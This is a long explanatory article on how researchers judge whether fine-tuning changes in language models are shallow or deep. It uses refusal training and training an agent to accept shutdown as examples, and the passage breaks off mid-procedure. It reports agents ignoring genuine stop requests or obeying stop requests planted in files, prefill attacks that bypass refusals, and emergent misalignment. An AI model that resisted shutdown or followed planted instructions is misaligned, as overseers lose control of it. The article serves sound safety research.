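# How to judge whether a fine-tuning change in a language model is shallow or deep

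## Fine-tuning and the different meanings of a shallow or deep change

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant, and to add or remove particular behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests or stopping work when told to. The training changes the numbers inside the model, and researchers often call the change shallow or deep. They use those words for at least six different properties, and a single change can be shallow in one sense and deep in another.

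### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token response takes 300 steps.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens within one step. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its own output to it:

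h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each layer contributed directly to a given token's score.

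The weights are the numbers in the matrices of these blocks. Training sets them, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular prompt, including the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations and, in turn, the token probabilities. A change that looks tiny at one of these levels can look large at another.

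### What fine-tuning does to the weights

The first stage, pre-training on large amounts of text, does not yet produce an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pre-trained. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009.

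Lambert sorts the later training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and training raises the probability of each token in the answer given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In its classic form, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes the score from a program, such as a unit test that the model's code must pass. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes the last two methods by whether the score comes from a learned judge or a program.

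All three methods change each weight matrix W they train to W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of ΔW. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes W and restricts the update to the form ΔW = BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output, is therefore at most r. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size Hu and colleagues quote for GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million entries, while LoRA with r = 4 adjusts about 98,000. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough. But a low-rank update from LoRA is not evidence that the model needed little change, because the developer chose the rank before training.

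Knowing which method was used to fine-tune a model is not enough to tell how much the model changed. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that adds behaviour the model could not reach before. It argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

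### A model trained to accept correction

Suppose developers have an assistant that uses software tools to work through long tasks, and they train it to accept correction and to stop when an authorised person tells it to. Deference is the trained tendency to accept correction, oversight or shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. This matters because a system with a partly learned goal can have a reason to resist further training that would change that goal.

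Suppose also that the training appears to work. Before it, the assistant ignored a fifth of stop requests, and afterwards it stops on every one in the developers' test set. Different mechanisms could produce that score. The model may now treat the operator's authority as a reason to stop, it may emit a stop command whenever it sees a phrase like "terminate immediately", or it may stop reliably only when it detects signs of a test. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) makes the same point about refusals, noting that one that follows deliberation looks identical from outside to one triggered by a keyword.

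The difference shows only when the situation changes, and current models' results can then change a lot. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and gave the models a tool for checking whether a request carried the trusted operator's signature. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of the tests built from one set of programming tasks and 11.7% of those built from a set of command-line tasks. In separate runs without the signature tool, stop requests were planted inside files and query results that the agents read during the command-line tasks, and the agents should have ignored these. Without the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4% of genuine requests in the command-line tasks, but it also stopped on 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored nearly half of the genuine requests and stopped on none of the planted ones.

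Gemini's result would be equally consistent with a stop response tied to the wording of the request and a cautious policy of stopping whenever authority is unclear. Better-designed behavioural tests can separate some such explanations, and measurements of weights and activations can separate others.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the discussion of shallow fine-tuning goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment (here, the training that makes it an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers fine-tuned a model of 65 billion parameters on exactly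 1,000 examples, with no preference training, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. The workers rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. With 13 safety examples in the training set, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

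The evidence from *LIMA* is indirect, because it shows how little data the training needs but not what the training changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the change token by token. They had a fine-tuned model write responses by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chosen token. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the chosen tokens were also the untuned model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly matters of style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Results were similar for three pairs of models, and the differences between the tuned and untuned models shrank as the response went on.

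Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the hypothesis. But their procedure is limited because the untuned model always continues from words that the fine-tuned model has written. They note that an untuned model can give the right answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The". Two models can therefore show only a handful of shifted tokens and still behave very differently when each writes its own response.

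Any competent pre-trained model can already produce a stop command, so training for deference changes when the model uses knowledge and capabilities it already has. The hypothesis does not address how firmly training establishes this change.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) that the hypothesis is also loosely worded. Some supporters call the change superficial because it needs few examples, others because it alters few parameters, and others because a good prompt can achieve the same result without training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a common measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. Programs of only 151 kilobytes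 were enough for strong performance on some tasks. With models that had only been pre-trained, reaching the best scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude, making it much easier to reach abilities the model already had. Whether that counts as superficial depends on which definition of the word is used.

### Six meanings of depth

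In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called safety training "shallow" when its effect falls mainly on the first few tokens of a response. They added that depth may have other dimensions, such as whether safety survives further training. In the table, the precursor is the checkpoint (saved weights) from before the training change, and the fine-tuned model is the checkpoint from after it.

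| What depth refers to | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens affected | The change is shallow if it alters token probabilities only at a few positions, usually the first, and deep if it alters them throughout the response. | Where in a response do the two models differ? |
| Layers affected | The change is shallow if a few layers, usually late ones, account for the new behaviour, and deep if it depends on layers throughout the network. | Which layers does the new behaviour need? |
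| Form of the weight update | The change is shallow if ΔW is small, or confined to few directions or few weights, and deep if it is large and spread out. | How much of the network did training alter, and in what pattern? |
| Representations or output gate | The change is shallow if the model assesses a prompt internally as before and only the step from assessment to output differs, and deep if the assessment itself differs. | Does the model represent the situation differently, or only act differently on the same representation? |
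| Difficulty of reversal | The change is shallow if a little further training or editing restores the old behaviour, and deep if that takes a lot. | What does it cost to undo the change? |
| Goal or habit | The change is shallow if a cue triggers the behaviour whatever its outcome is worth, and deep if the behaviour depends on the current value of that outcome. | Does the behaviour stop when its outcome loses its value? |

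An output gate would matter a good deal for deference. A model could still represent a stop request as an obstacle to its task, as the precursor did, but comply because training had changed only the last step before the output. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained to refuse may avoid a prohibited output while retaining much of the internal structure tied to the concept.

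The distinction between goal and habit comes from animal psychology, where experimenters make an outcome worthless and watch whether the animal keeps working for it. Of the meanings of "deep", this one fits the word least well, because a habit can be very hard to train away. Habitual deference would be shallow by this distinction but deep if judged by how hard it is to reverse.

Papers commonly call the layers near the input shallow and those near the output deep. *VISIT* (2023), for example, describes the residual stream as carrying the input "into deeper layers". Many people would call a change confined to these "deep layers" a shallow change, so "early" and "late" are clearer words for layers.

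Refusal training can be shallow in one sense and deep in another, even in the same model. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) removed the 1.3% of computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had identified as critical for safety alone. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the success rate of harmful requests rose from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by little more than one point. Refusal in this model is shallow when judged by the number of units it relies on. But Li and Kim also compared safety-trained models with models that had received only instruction training. They measured how far the internal state moved when they added the beginning of a refusal or of a harmful answer to the prompt. In the safety-trained models, the two additions had clearly different effects in every layer, including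 the earliest. Li and Kim describe this as necessary but not sufficient evidence for their account. The removal experiment is also limited, because it shows which units refusal needs, but training may have altered many others.

### The precursor and the matched control

Every question in the table is about the difference between two checkpoints, so what the answer means depends on the choice of precursor. For the deferential assistant, the right precursor is the assistant just before deference training. Comparing it with the raw pre-trained model would mix deference with everything else the assistant learned after pre-training.

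Researchers who rely on released models also have to check that one checkpoint descends from the other. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the weights of a released fine-tuned version of the small model OLMo 2 1B with those of the main release of its base model. The cosine similarity was 0.00, but it should be close to 1 between a fine-tuned model and its parent. The actual parent was a checkpoint on another branch of the repository, with a similarity of 0.995. Subtracting the weights had not revealed the error, because the difference between the two unrelated models still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update.

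Comparing a fine-tuned model with the right precursor shows what changed during training, but not which part of the change is due to the content of the training data, because any fine-tuning moves the weights, shifts activations and disturbs some behaviour. To isolate the effect of the content, researchers can use a matched control, which is a second fine-tune of the same precursor with the same settings and amount of training but without the content in question. Altaf fine-tuned two small models separately on instruction data, Wikipedia articles, Python code and Wikipedia articles with their words in scrambled order. The instruction updates were far more concentrated in a few directions than random noise, but the Wikipedia and code updates were concentrated to a similar degree, and the scrambled text updates were the most concentrated. Without these controls, the concentration of the instruction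 updates might have been mistaken for a signature of alignment.

Altaf gave each run the same number of tokens, but Python files are long, so one code run took about 700 training steps, compared with about 1,850 for instruction data. Altaf therefore added a code run matched on steps instead. Altaf also repeated most of the runs with a different random seed to see how much the results varied by chance. For preference training, the control used the same pairs of answers but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of them at random, which left no consistent preference to learn.

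A control for deference could be a copy of the precursor trained for the same number of steps on agent sessions of the same length and format, but in which nobody corrects or stops the agent. If its weights and activations change in the same way as the deferential model's, the change comes from training on agent sessions, not deference. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) calls for another comparison, with a system that behaves the same during the test but for a different reason, such as a prompt. Here that would be the precursor with a system prompt telling it to obey every stop request. If it stops as often as the trained model, then stopping frequency can't explain any internal difference between the two.

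## Which output tokens does the change affect?

The most direct way to compare a fine-tuned model with its precursor is to give both the same text and look at what each would write next. Doing this at every position of a response shows where the training made a difference. Lin and colleagues did it by checking how highly the untuned model ranked each token the fine-tuned model chose. Because a token can lose half its probability and still rank first, much of the later work compares the two models' full probability distributions.

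### Measuring the divergence at each position

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and one fixed response to each. A person, another model or either of the two checkpoints can write the responses.
2. Run both checkpoints on each prompt and response, without letting either generate any text, and record their next-token distributions at every position.
3. At each position, compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions.
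4. Average the results over the responses and plot them against position.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If P is the fine-tuned model's distribution at some position and Q is the precursor's, then

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In words: for each token, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the fine-tuned model makes it, then average these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability under the fine-tuned model. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

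For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, "I" and "Sure". If training raises the probability of "I" from 10% to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If it raises the probability from 40% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.55.

The order of P and Q matters. If the precursor gives a token a 10% chance, and the fine-tuned model gives it zero and shares that 10% among the other tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, then D_KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.11 but D_KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two directions, and *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that stays finite. Curves from different papers are therefore not always on the same scale.

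### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues based their claim that safety training is shallow on this kind of plot. They had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with broken safeguards answer the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI safety benchmark. On these answers, they measured the divergence between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and between Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

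The chat models would hardly ever write such answers themselves, so the plot shows how much effect the safety training still has once a response has gone wrong.

A further experiment showed why the opening of a response can matter so much. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the untuned Llama-2-7B was made to start with similar words, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned how to continue a refusal during pre-training, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

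After the opening tokens of a response, the chat model's probabilities are close to those of the untuned model, so it tends to continue as the untuned model would. This explains a family of attacks that work by getting a response past its usual opening. The probabilities of the early tokens also change most when further training on harmful examples undoes the refusals.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 recovery examples. In half of the draws from these examples, the refusal came straight after the harmful instruction, and in the other half it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learned to break off such answers. The rest of the training used ordinary instructions answered by the original model. Afterwards, the divergence from the untuned model was much higher at late token positions. When the researchers began the response with 40 harmful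 tokens, the model continued with harmful content in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general usefulness, dropped slightly from 51.8 to 49.5.

Qi and colleagues relied on the 4.5% figure as evidence of greater safety. They did not treat the higher curve as proof, because KL divergence measures only how much two distributions differ, not which is safer.

### Why the change gathers at the start

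Qi and colleagues argued that ordinary training leaves the later tokens unchanged because it rarely includes recovery examples, in which a response gives the first step of a dangerous recipe and then switches to a refusal. People writing example answers do not produce such strange texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom produces a harmful opening to recover from.

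Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derived a formal version for training that scores complete responses. Let y be a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, and let Harm(y) be a number from 0 to 1. Training lowers

λ · E[Harm(y)] + D_KL(P ‖ P_base)

where λ sets how much harm counts and the second term penalises any departure from the precursor. Two quantities matter at each position t. The expected harm h_t is the average harm of the finished response, given the tokens up to and including y_t, if the model writes the rest itself. The score function s_t = ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the token y_t more probable after the tokens y_<t that precede it.

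The average harm is a sum over all possible responses of probability times harm. Since ∇P = P · ∇ log P, its gradient is

∇E[Harm] = E[Harm(y) · ∇ log P(y)] = Σ_t E[Harm(y) · s_t]

The second equality holds because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Now take a single position t. The score s_t depends only on tokens up to y_t, so averaging over everything that might follow replaces Harm(y) with h_t, and the term becomes E[h_t · s_t]. For any given prefix, the score also averages to zero over the possible next tokens, because probabilities sum to one and raising some must lower others. When one factor of a product has mean zero, the mean of the product is a covariance:

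∇E[Harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov(h_t, s_t | y_<t) ]

If h_t has the same value whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero. So once the tokens already written determine whether the response is harmful, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the last position that matters the harm horizon. More data or better optimisation would not move it, because the objective provides no gradient beyond it.

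In a simple example, a response has two tokens. The first begins either a refusal or a harmful answer, and the harmful beginning has probability p = 0.8. The second only selects between two wordings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The logistic function converts one adjustable number, a, into the probabilities for the first token, and another, b, into those for the second. Harm is 1 after a harmful beginning and 0 after a refusal.

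- For the first token, h₁ is 1 for the harmful beginning and 0 for the refusal. The scores with respect to a are 0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 × (−0.8) = 0.16, so training lowers a and makes harmful beginnings rarer.
- For the second token, after a harmful beginning, h₂ is 1 for both wordings. The scores with respect to b are 0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.9) = 0. After a refusal h₂ is 0 for both wordings, and the covariance is again zero. Training never changes b.

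Suppose instead that after a harmful first token, the model continues with probability 0.9 and breaks off with probability 0.1, which makes the response harmless. The second position then contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 to the gradient, compared with 0.144 from the first. But its contribution shrinks as the model begins harmfully less often. When training has reduced harmful beginnings to 1%, the second position contributes only 0.0009, and the model gets almost no further training in breaking off. Recovery examples avoid this problem because the developers supply the harmful beginnings.

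In practice, the opening of a response does not fully determine whether the response is harmful. The untuned Llama still gave a harmful response in 16.4% of cases after "I cannot". For such cases, Young proves that the squared size of the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the variance in expected harm that the token there resolves, so the gradient is small where the token resolves little variance.

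In the example, a and b are separate numbers, but a language model uses the same weights at every position, so an adjustment that improves the first token will also disturb later ones. Young shows that this alone can raise the divergence at late positions above zero, even though the change there has nothing to do with harm. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones for Llama 3.1 8B. The late value is well above zero, but it could have the same cause, so it does not show that safety training reached the later tokens. Young proposes measuring the probability, at the same positions, that the model turns back to a refusal. If that probability is no higher than in the precursor, the late divergence is a side effect.

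### Tokens that the precursor already predicts

Young's theorem does not directly apply to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in an example answer, whether or not the token affects harm. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO based on autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue whatever kind of text has begun. In their formal version, after some position in the training response, the precursor gives each next token of that response a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small.

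Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the precursor gives it 99%, the push is a hundredth of its maximum. Training on the later tokens of a refusal therefore changes the model little, because the precursor can already predict them from the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove that this remains true over many training steps, provided the steps are small enough.

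Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both gave the next token a much higher probability after the first few positions than at the start. But the proof assumes a probability close to 1, and Lyu and colleagues defend values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum. Their measurements therefore support a weaker training signal at late positions, but not the near-absence of a signal in the theorem.

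Suppose developers train a model to end every refusal with an unusual fixed sentence. Lyu and colleagues' argument implies that supervised fine-tuning should change the model's predictions at that sentence, however late it comes, because the precursor gives it a low probability. A reward for harmlessness should not change them if Young's argument is right, because the opening has already determined whether the response is harmful. A late peak in the curve could therefore reflect the training method as much as the behaviour.

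Bach and colleagues also attribute the pattern to weak gradients at late positions, but their argument is less formal. They argue that early tokens influence everything that follows, while later tokens depend on long contexts that dilute the signal, so safety training remains incomplete towards the end of a response. As a sign of this, they count base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. They found more of these in harmful contexts than in harmless ones (45 against 30 at the first positions, and 35 against 25 from position 15 on), and most were punctuation and formatting.

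This count is weak evidence of incomplete training. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever two distributions differ, some tokens must be more probable under the base model. Training has already made those tokens less likely. The count also compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the mismatch between releases. Bach and colleagues' intervention is more informative. As the model wrote, they lowered the probability of tokens that the base model preferred. When a response began with four harmful tokens, this cut the rate of harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most other benchmarks. Exaggerating the difference between the two models at every position evidently helps, whatever the reason training left it small.

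### Training that reaches later tokens

Methods other than recovery examples can also change later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order of the training data. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with the safety training removed, and used DPO to train them on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, sorted from easy to hard, in three stages. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference against which DPO measures change.

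They did not use KL divergence. For 200 unsafe responses from the test set, they computed the suppression at each position:

δ(t) = log P_unaligned(y_t | x, y_<t) − log P_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppression measures how much less likely the trained model makes the actual next token of the unsafe response. Unlike KL, it distinguishes a decrease in the token's probability from an increase. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression across the three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with the staged method.

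By this measure, even standard DPO had a considerable effect far beyond the opening of the response. One reason may be that DPO directly lowers the probability of complete unsafe responses. The staged method increased total suppression across all positions about threefold, slightly more than the 2.7-fold increase between positions 20 and 100. So the change grew by a similar factor at nearly all positions and remained about as concentrated at early ones.

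Measuring suppression also doesn't show what the model would write instead, which might be a refusal, a different harmful sentence or nonsense. Kumar and colleagues ran behavioural tests that forced responses to begin with harmful tokens. The attack success rate was lower with the staged method than with standard DPO, at 23.5% versus 60.0% on Qwen3-8B, 15.3% versus 34.2% on Yi-1.5-9B and 29.1% versus 41.6% on Llama-3-8B. The increase in suppression does correspond to safer behaviour, though the gain on Llama is modest.

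### A safety signal late in the response

A model may fail to refuse late in a response even though its activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested refusals after harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens, much longer than those in earlier work. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. A version with recovery training refused 58.1%, so this training also became less effective as the harmful opening grew longer.

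Inserting the assistant header, the short run of special tokens that marks the start of the assistant's turn, into the middle of the response often made models break off and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused in fewer than 25% of cases after 100 harmful tokens, but with the header it refused in more than 95%, even after 500.

Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, which classify text using a weighted sum of the model's activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations. They sampled the conversations every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into the response. Probes at the inserted header were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, while probes at the last ordinary token were consistently less accurate. Even in a DeepSeek model that seldom refused after the insertion, a probe could detect harmful text from the activations at the header.

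Fine-tuning changed the output of these models mainly in the early tokens, but information about harm was available at any position. A flat KL curve at late positions is therefore not evidence that the model has lost this information. The information may be present without affecting the output.

It is harder to tell how much of this signal comes from safety training, because a pre-trained model was trained on a great deal of text about crime and danger, and a probe on its activations might do nearly as well. Checking this would require running the same probe on the model from before safety training. The weaker results at ordinary tokens could also mean that the model may make its assessment only when the header prompts it to, rather than maintaining one as it writes. The refusals after insertion are better evidence than the probe because they show that the information can change the output.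 Activation stitching, which runs one checkpoint on the activations of another, can locate the difference between the two more precisely.

### Changes tied to input tokens

The header results suggest that a trained change can depend on particular tokens in the input. Zhang and colleagues found that the word "assistant" inside the header often gave the clearest signal, and that any special token from the header worked far better than a line break in the same place. These tokens appear at the start of every answer a chat model gives, including every refusal in its safety training, so its refusals could easily come to depend on them.

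Something similar seems to happen with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties some of this misalignment to the tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that formats a conversation. Since the template surrounds every prompt, a change attached to it could appear in conversations unrelated to the training data. Models with emergent misalignment also give many more misaligned answers when the template labels them as the assistant than when it labels them as a second user.

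Developers can test whether a change depends on the prompt template by varying the input. A plot over output positions cannot show this dependence, because every response in it follows the same template. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately under five prompt templates and tested each resulting model under templates other than the one used to train it. For the deferential assistant, developers could repeat the stop requests with the usual role labels, with different labels and with none. If the assistant stops only under the training template, the change depends on a few input tokens, regardless of the shape of the curve over its output.

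### Choosing the responses and reading the curve

The shape of the curve depends heavily on which responses the researchers fix in step 1. On harmful answers, the curve shows whether training affects a response that is already harmful. On the fine-tuned model's own refusals, the two models' predictions will look similar at late positions because the precursor is only continuing a refusal that has already started. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) uses the fine-tuned model's outputs, while *Reducing the Safety Tax* uses 500 responses by the base model to harmful prompts. Measuring on both kinds, and on responses that neither checkpoint generated, shows how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

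Responses differ in length, so position 200 may be the middle of one and the end of another. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) warns that absolute positions can mislead for this reason. *Sparse but Critical* divides each position by the length of its response, which makes endings comparable but can hide a change to the opening, because the first five tokens of a 300-token response take up less than 2% of the axis.

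Changes unrelated to safety can also be concentrated in the early tokens. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-tuned models differ less from their base models at later tokens, and *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports the same decline. An assistant trained only to be friendly might open with "Of course!", which would produce a high early peak in its difference from the base model. A matched control shows how much of the peak comes from such habits.

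A word such as "Sorry" may show a high divergence only because it nearly always comes first in the response. *Reducing the Safety Tax* separates the effect of particular words from the effect of their position. For each token type that occurs at least 15 times, it computes the mean divergence, then subtracts the average divergence at the positions where that token appears.

But discarding every token that looks like style would be a mistake. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) studied a Llama model that became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. They measured how much the fine-tuning raised the probability of each response token in the training data. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. Expressions of unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were common among the tokens with the largest increases, while medical terms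 were rare.

Masud and Parvez then trained a smaller Llama model on the same text, leaving the 40% of tokens with the highest scores out of the loss. The model gave misaligned answers to 0.4% of unrelated questions, compared with 8.6% after normal training and 8.0% when they left out a random 40%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model tends to give high-scoring tokens low probability, so leaving them out removes more of the training signal than leaving out random tokens. They also ran each condition only once, and in a Qwen model the link to expressions of certainty largely disappeared after they controlled for how predictable the words were. Still, training on words that a reader might dismiss as tone may have caused much of the change in character.

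The last difficulty is that some behaviours have no early decision point. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses a request and then commits to a decision. The position of the peak in divergence depends on which precursor the model is compared with. Against an unaligned model that follows the same format, the divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, but against the base model, which starts answering at once, it is high from the first token. In *Sparse but Critical*, which examined reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning, the average divergence was high at the start, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. Individual responses had peaks scattered throughout, which averaging can smooth out.

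Deference probably belongs with these cases. An agent may work for thousands of tokens before anyone tells it to stop, and it may reason about the request before acting on it. Counting positions from the start of the session would scatter the relevant tokens across the plot, so it makes more sense to count from the stop request, and separately from the token where the agent commits to its next action. An agent that ignores the request at one step can still stop at the next, so whether it defers stays undecided for longer than whether a model refuses in a single answer.

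Developers can also measure recovery here, as Young advises. They can take recorded sessions in which an agent carried on after a stop request, cut them off 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens after the request, and measure how often the deferential model and its precursor stop when continuing from that point. If the deferential model stops reliably straight after the request but no more often than its precursor 100 tokens later, the fine-tuning has affected only the first few tokens after the request.

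## Which layers does the change affect?

Comparing token probabilities shows where in a response a fine-tuned model differs from its precursor. To see which layers differ, researchers draw a layer profile, which plots a measure of change against layer position. The measure can be the size of each layer's weight update, or the difference between the two models' activations at each layer on the same prompts.

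### Weight profiles and activation profiles

A weight profile needs only the two checkpoints. For each layer, the researcher subtracts the old matrices from the new ones and takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this for the four attention matrices of each layer:

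change(ℓ) = √( Σ_W ‖W_fine-tuned − W_precursor‖² )

The change from fine-tuning OLMo2-13B was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer.

To build an activation profile, a researcher runs both checkpoints on the same prompts and compares the residual stream after each layer. Zhao and colleagues compared released base models with their supervised fine-tuned versions. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is higher when prompts that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other, and equals 1 when the pattern of similarities is the same. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations stayed below 1 through most of the network and exceeded 12 at the end.

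Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers receive the largest updates because the training signal weakens as it travels back from the output. But activations can change most in late layers even if every layer receives the same update, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If fine-tuning shifts each layer's output by a vector of length δ, the stream has moved by δ after one layer and by up to 30δ after thirty. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) derives a bound of this kind that grows in proportion to the number of layers when updates are of equal size. A larger change in late activations is therefore not evidence that the late layers' own weights changed most.

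### The equal-step control

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested how much of the activation profile comes from larger updates in late layers, using 240 fine-tuning runs on fifteen models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded activations for 290 fixed inputs at seven depths and measured how much fine-tuning changed them by Procrustes distance. This measure centres the activations from before and after fine-tuning, scales them to the same size, rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and takes the remaining distance. It runs from 0 to √2 (about 1.41). The slope of a line fitted to the seven distances shows how strongly the change grows towards the output.

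The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods. Architecture mostly determined how sharply the change was concentrated. By CKA, the last layer accounted for 98% of the change in GPT-2 medium but only 47% in Pythia-160M, so profiles from different model families are hard to compare.

The equal-step control makes every layer take a step of the same relative size:

1. Before each training step, save a copy of the weights.
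2. Let the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, take its normal step.
3. For each layer, compute the norm of the step, ‖ΔW‖, and the norm of the saved weights, ‖W‖.
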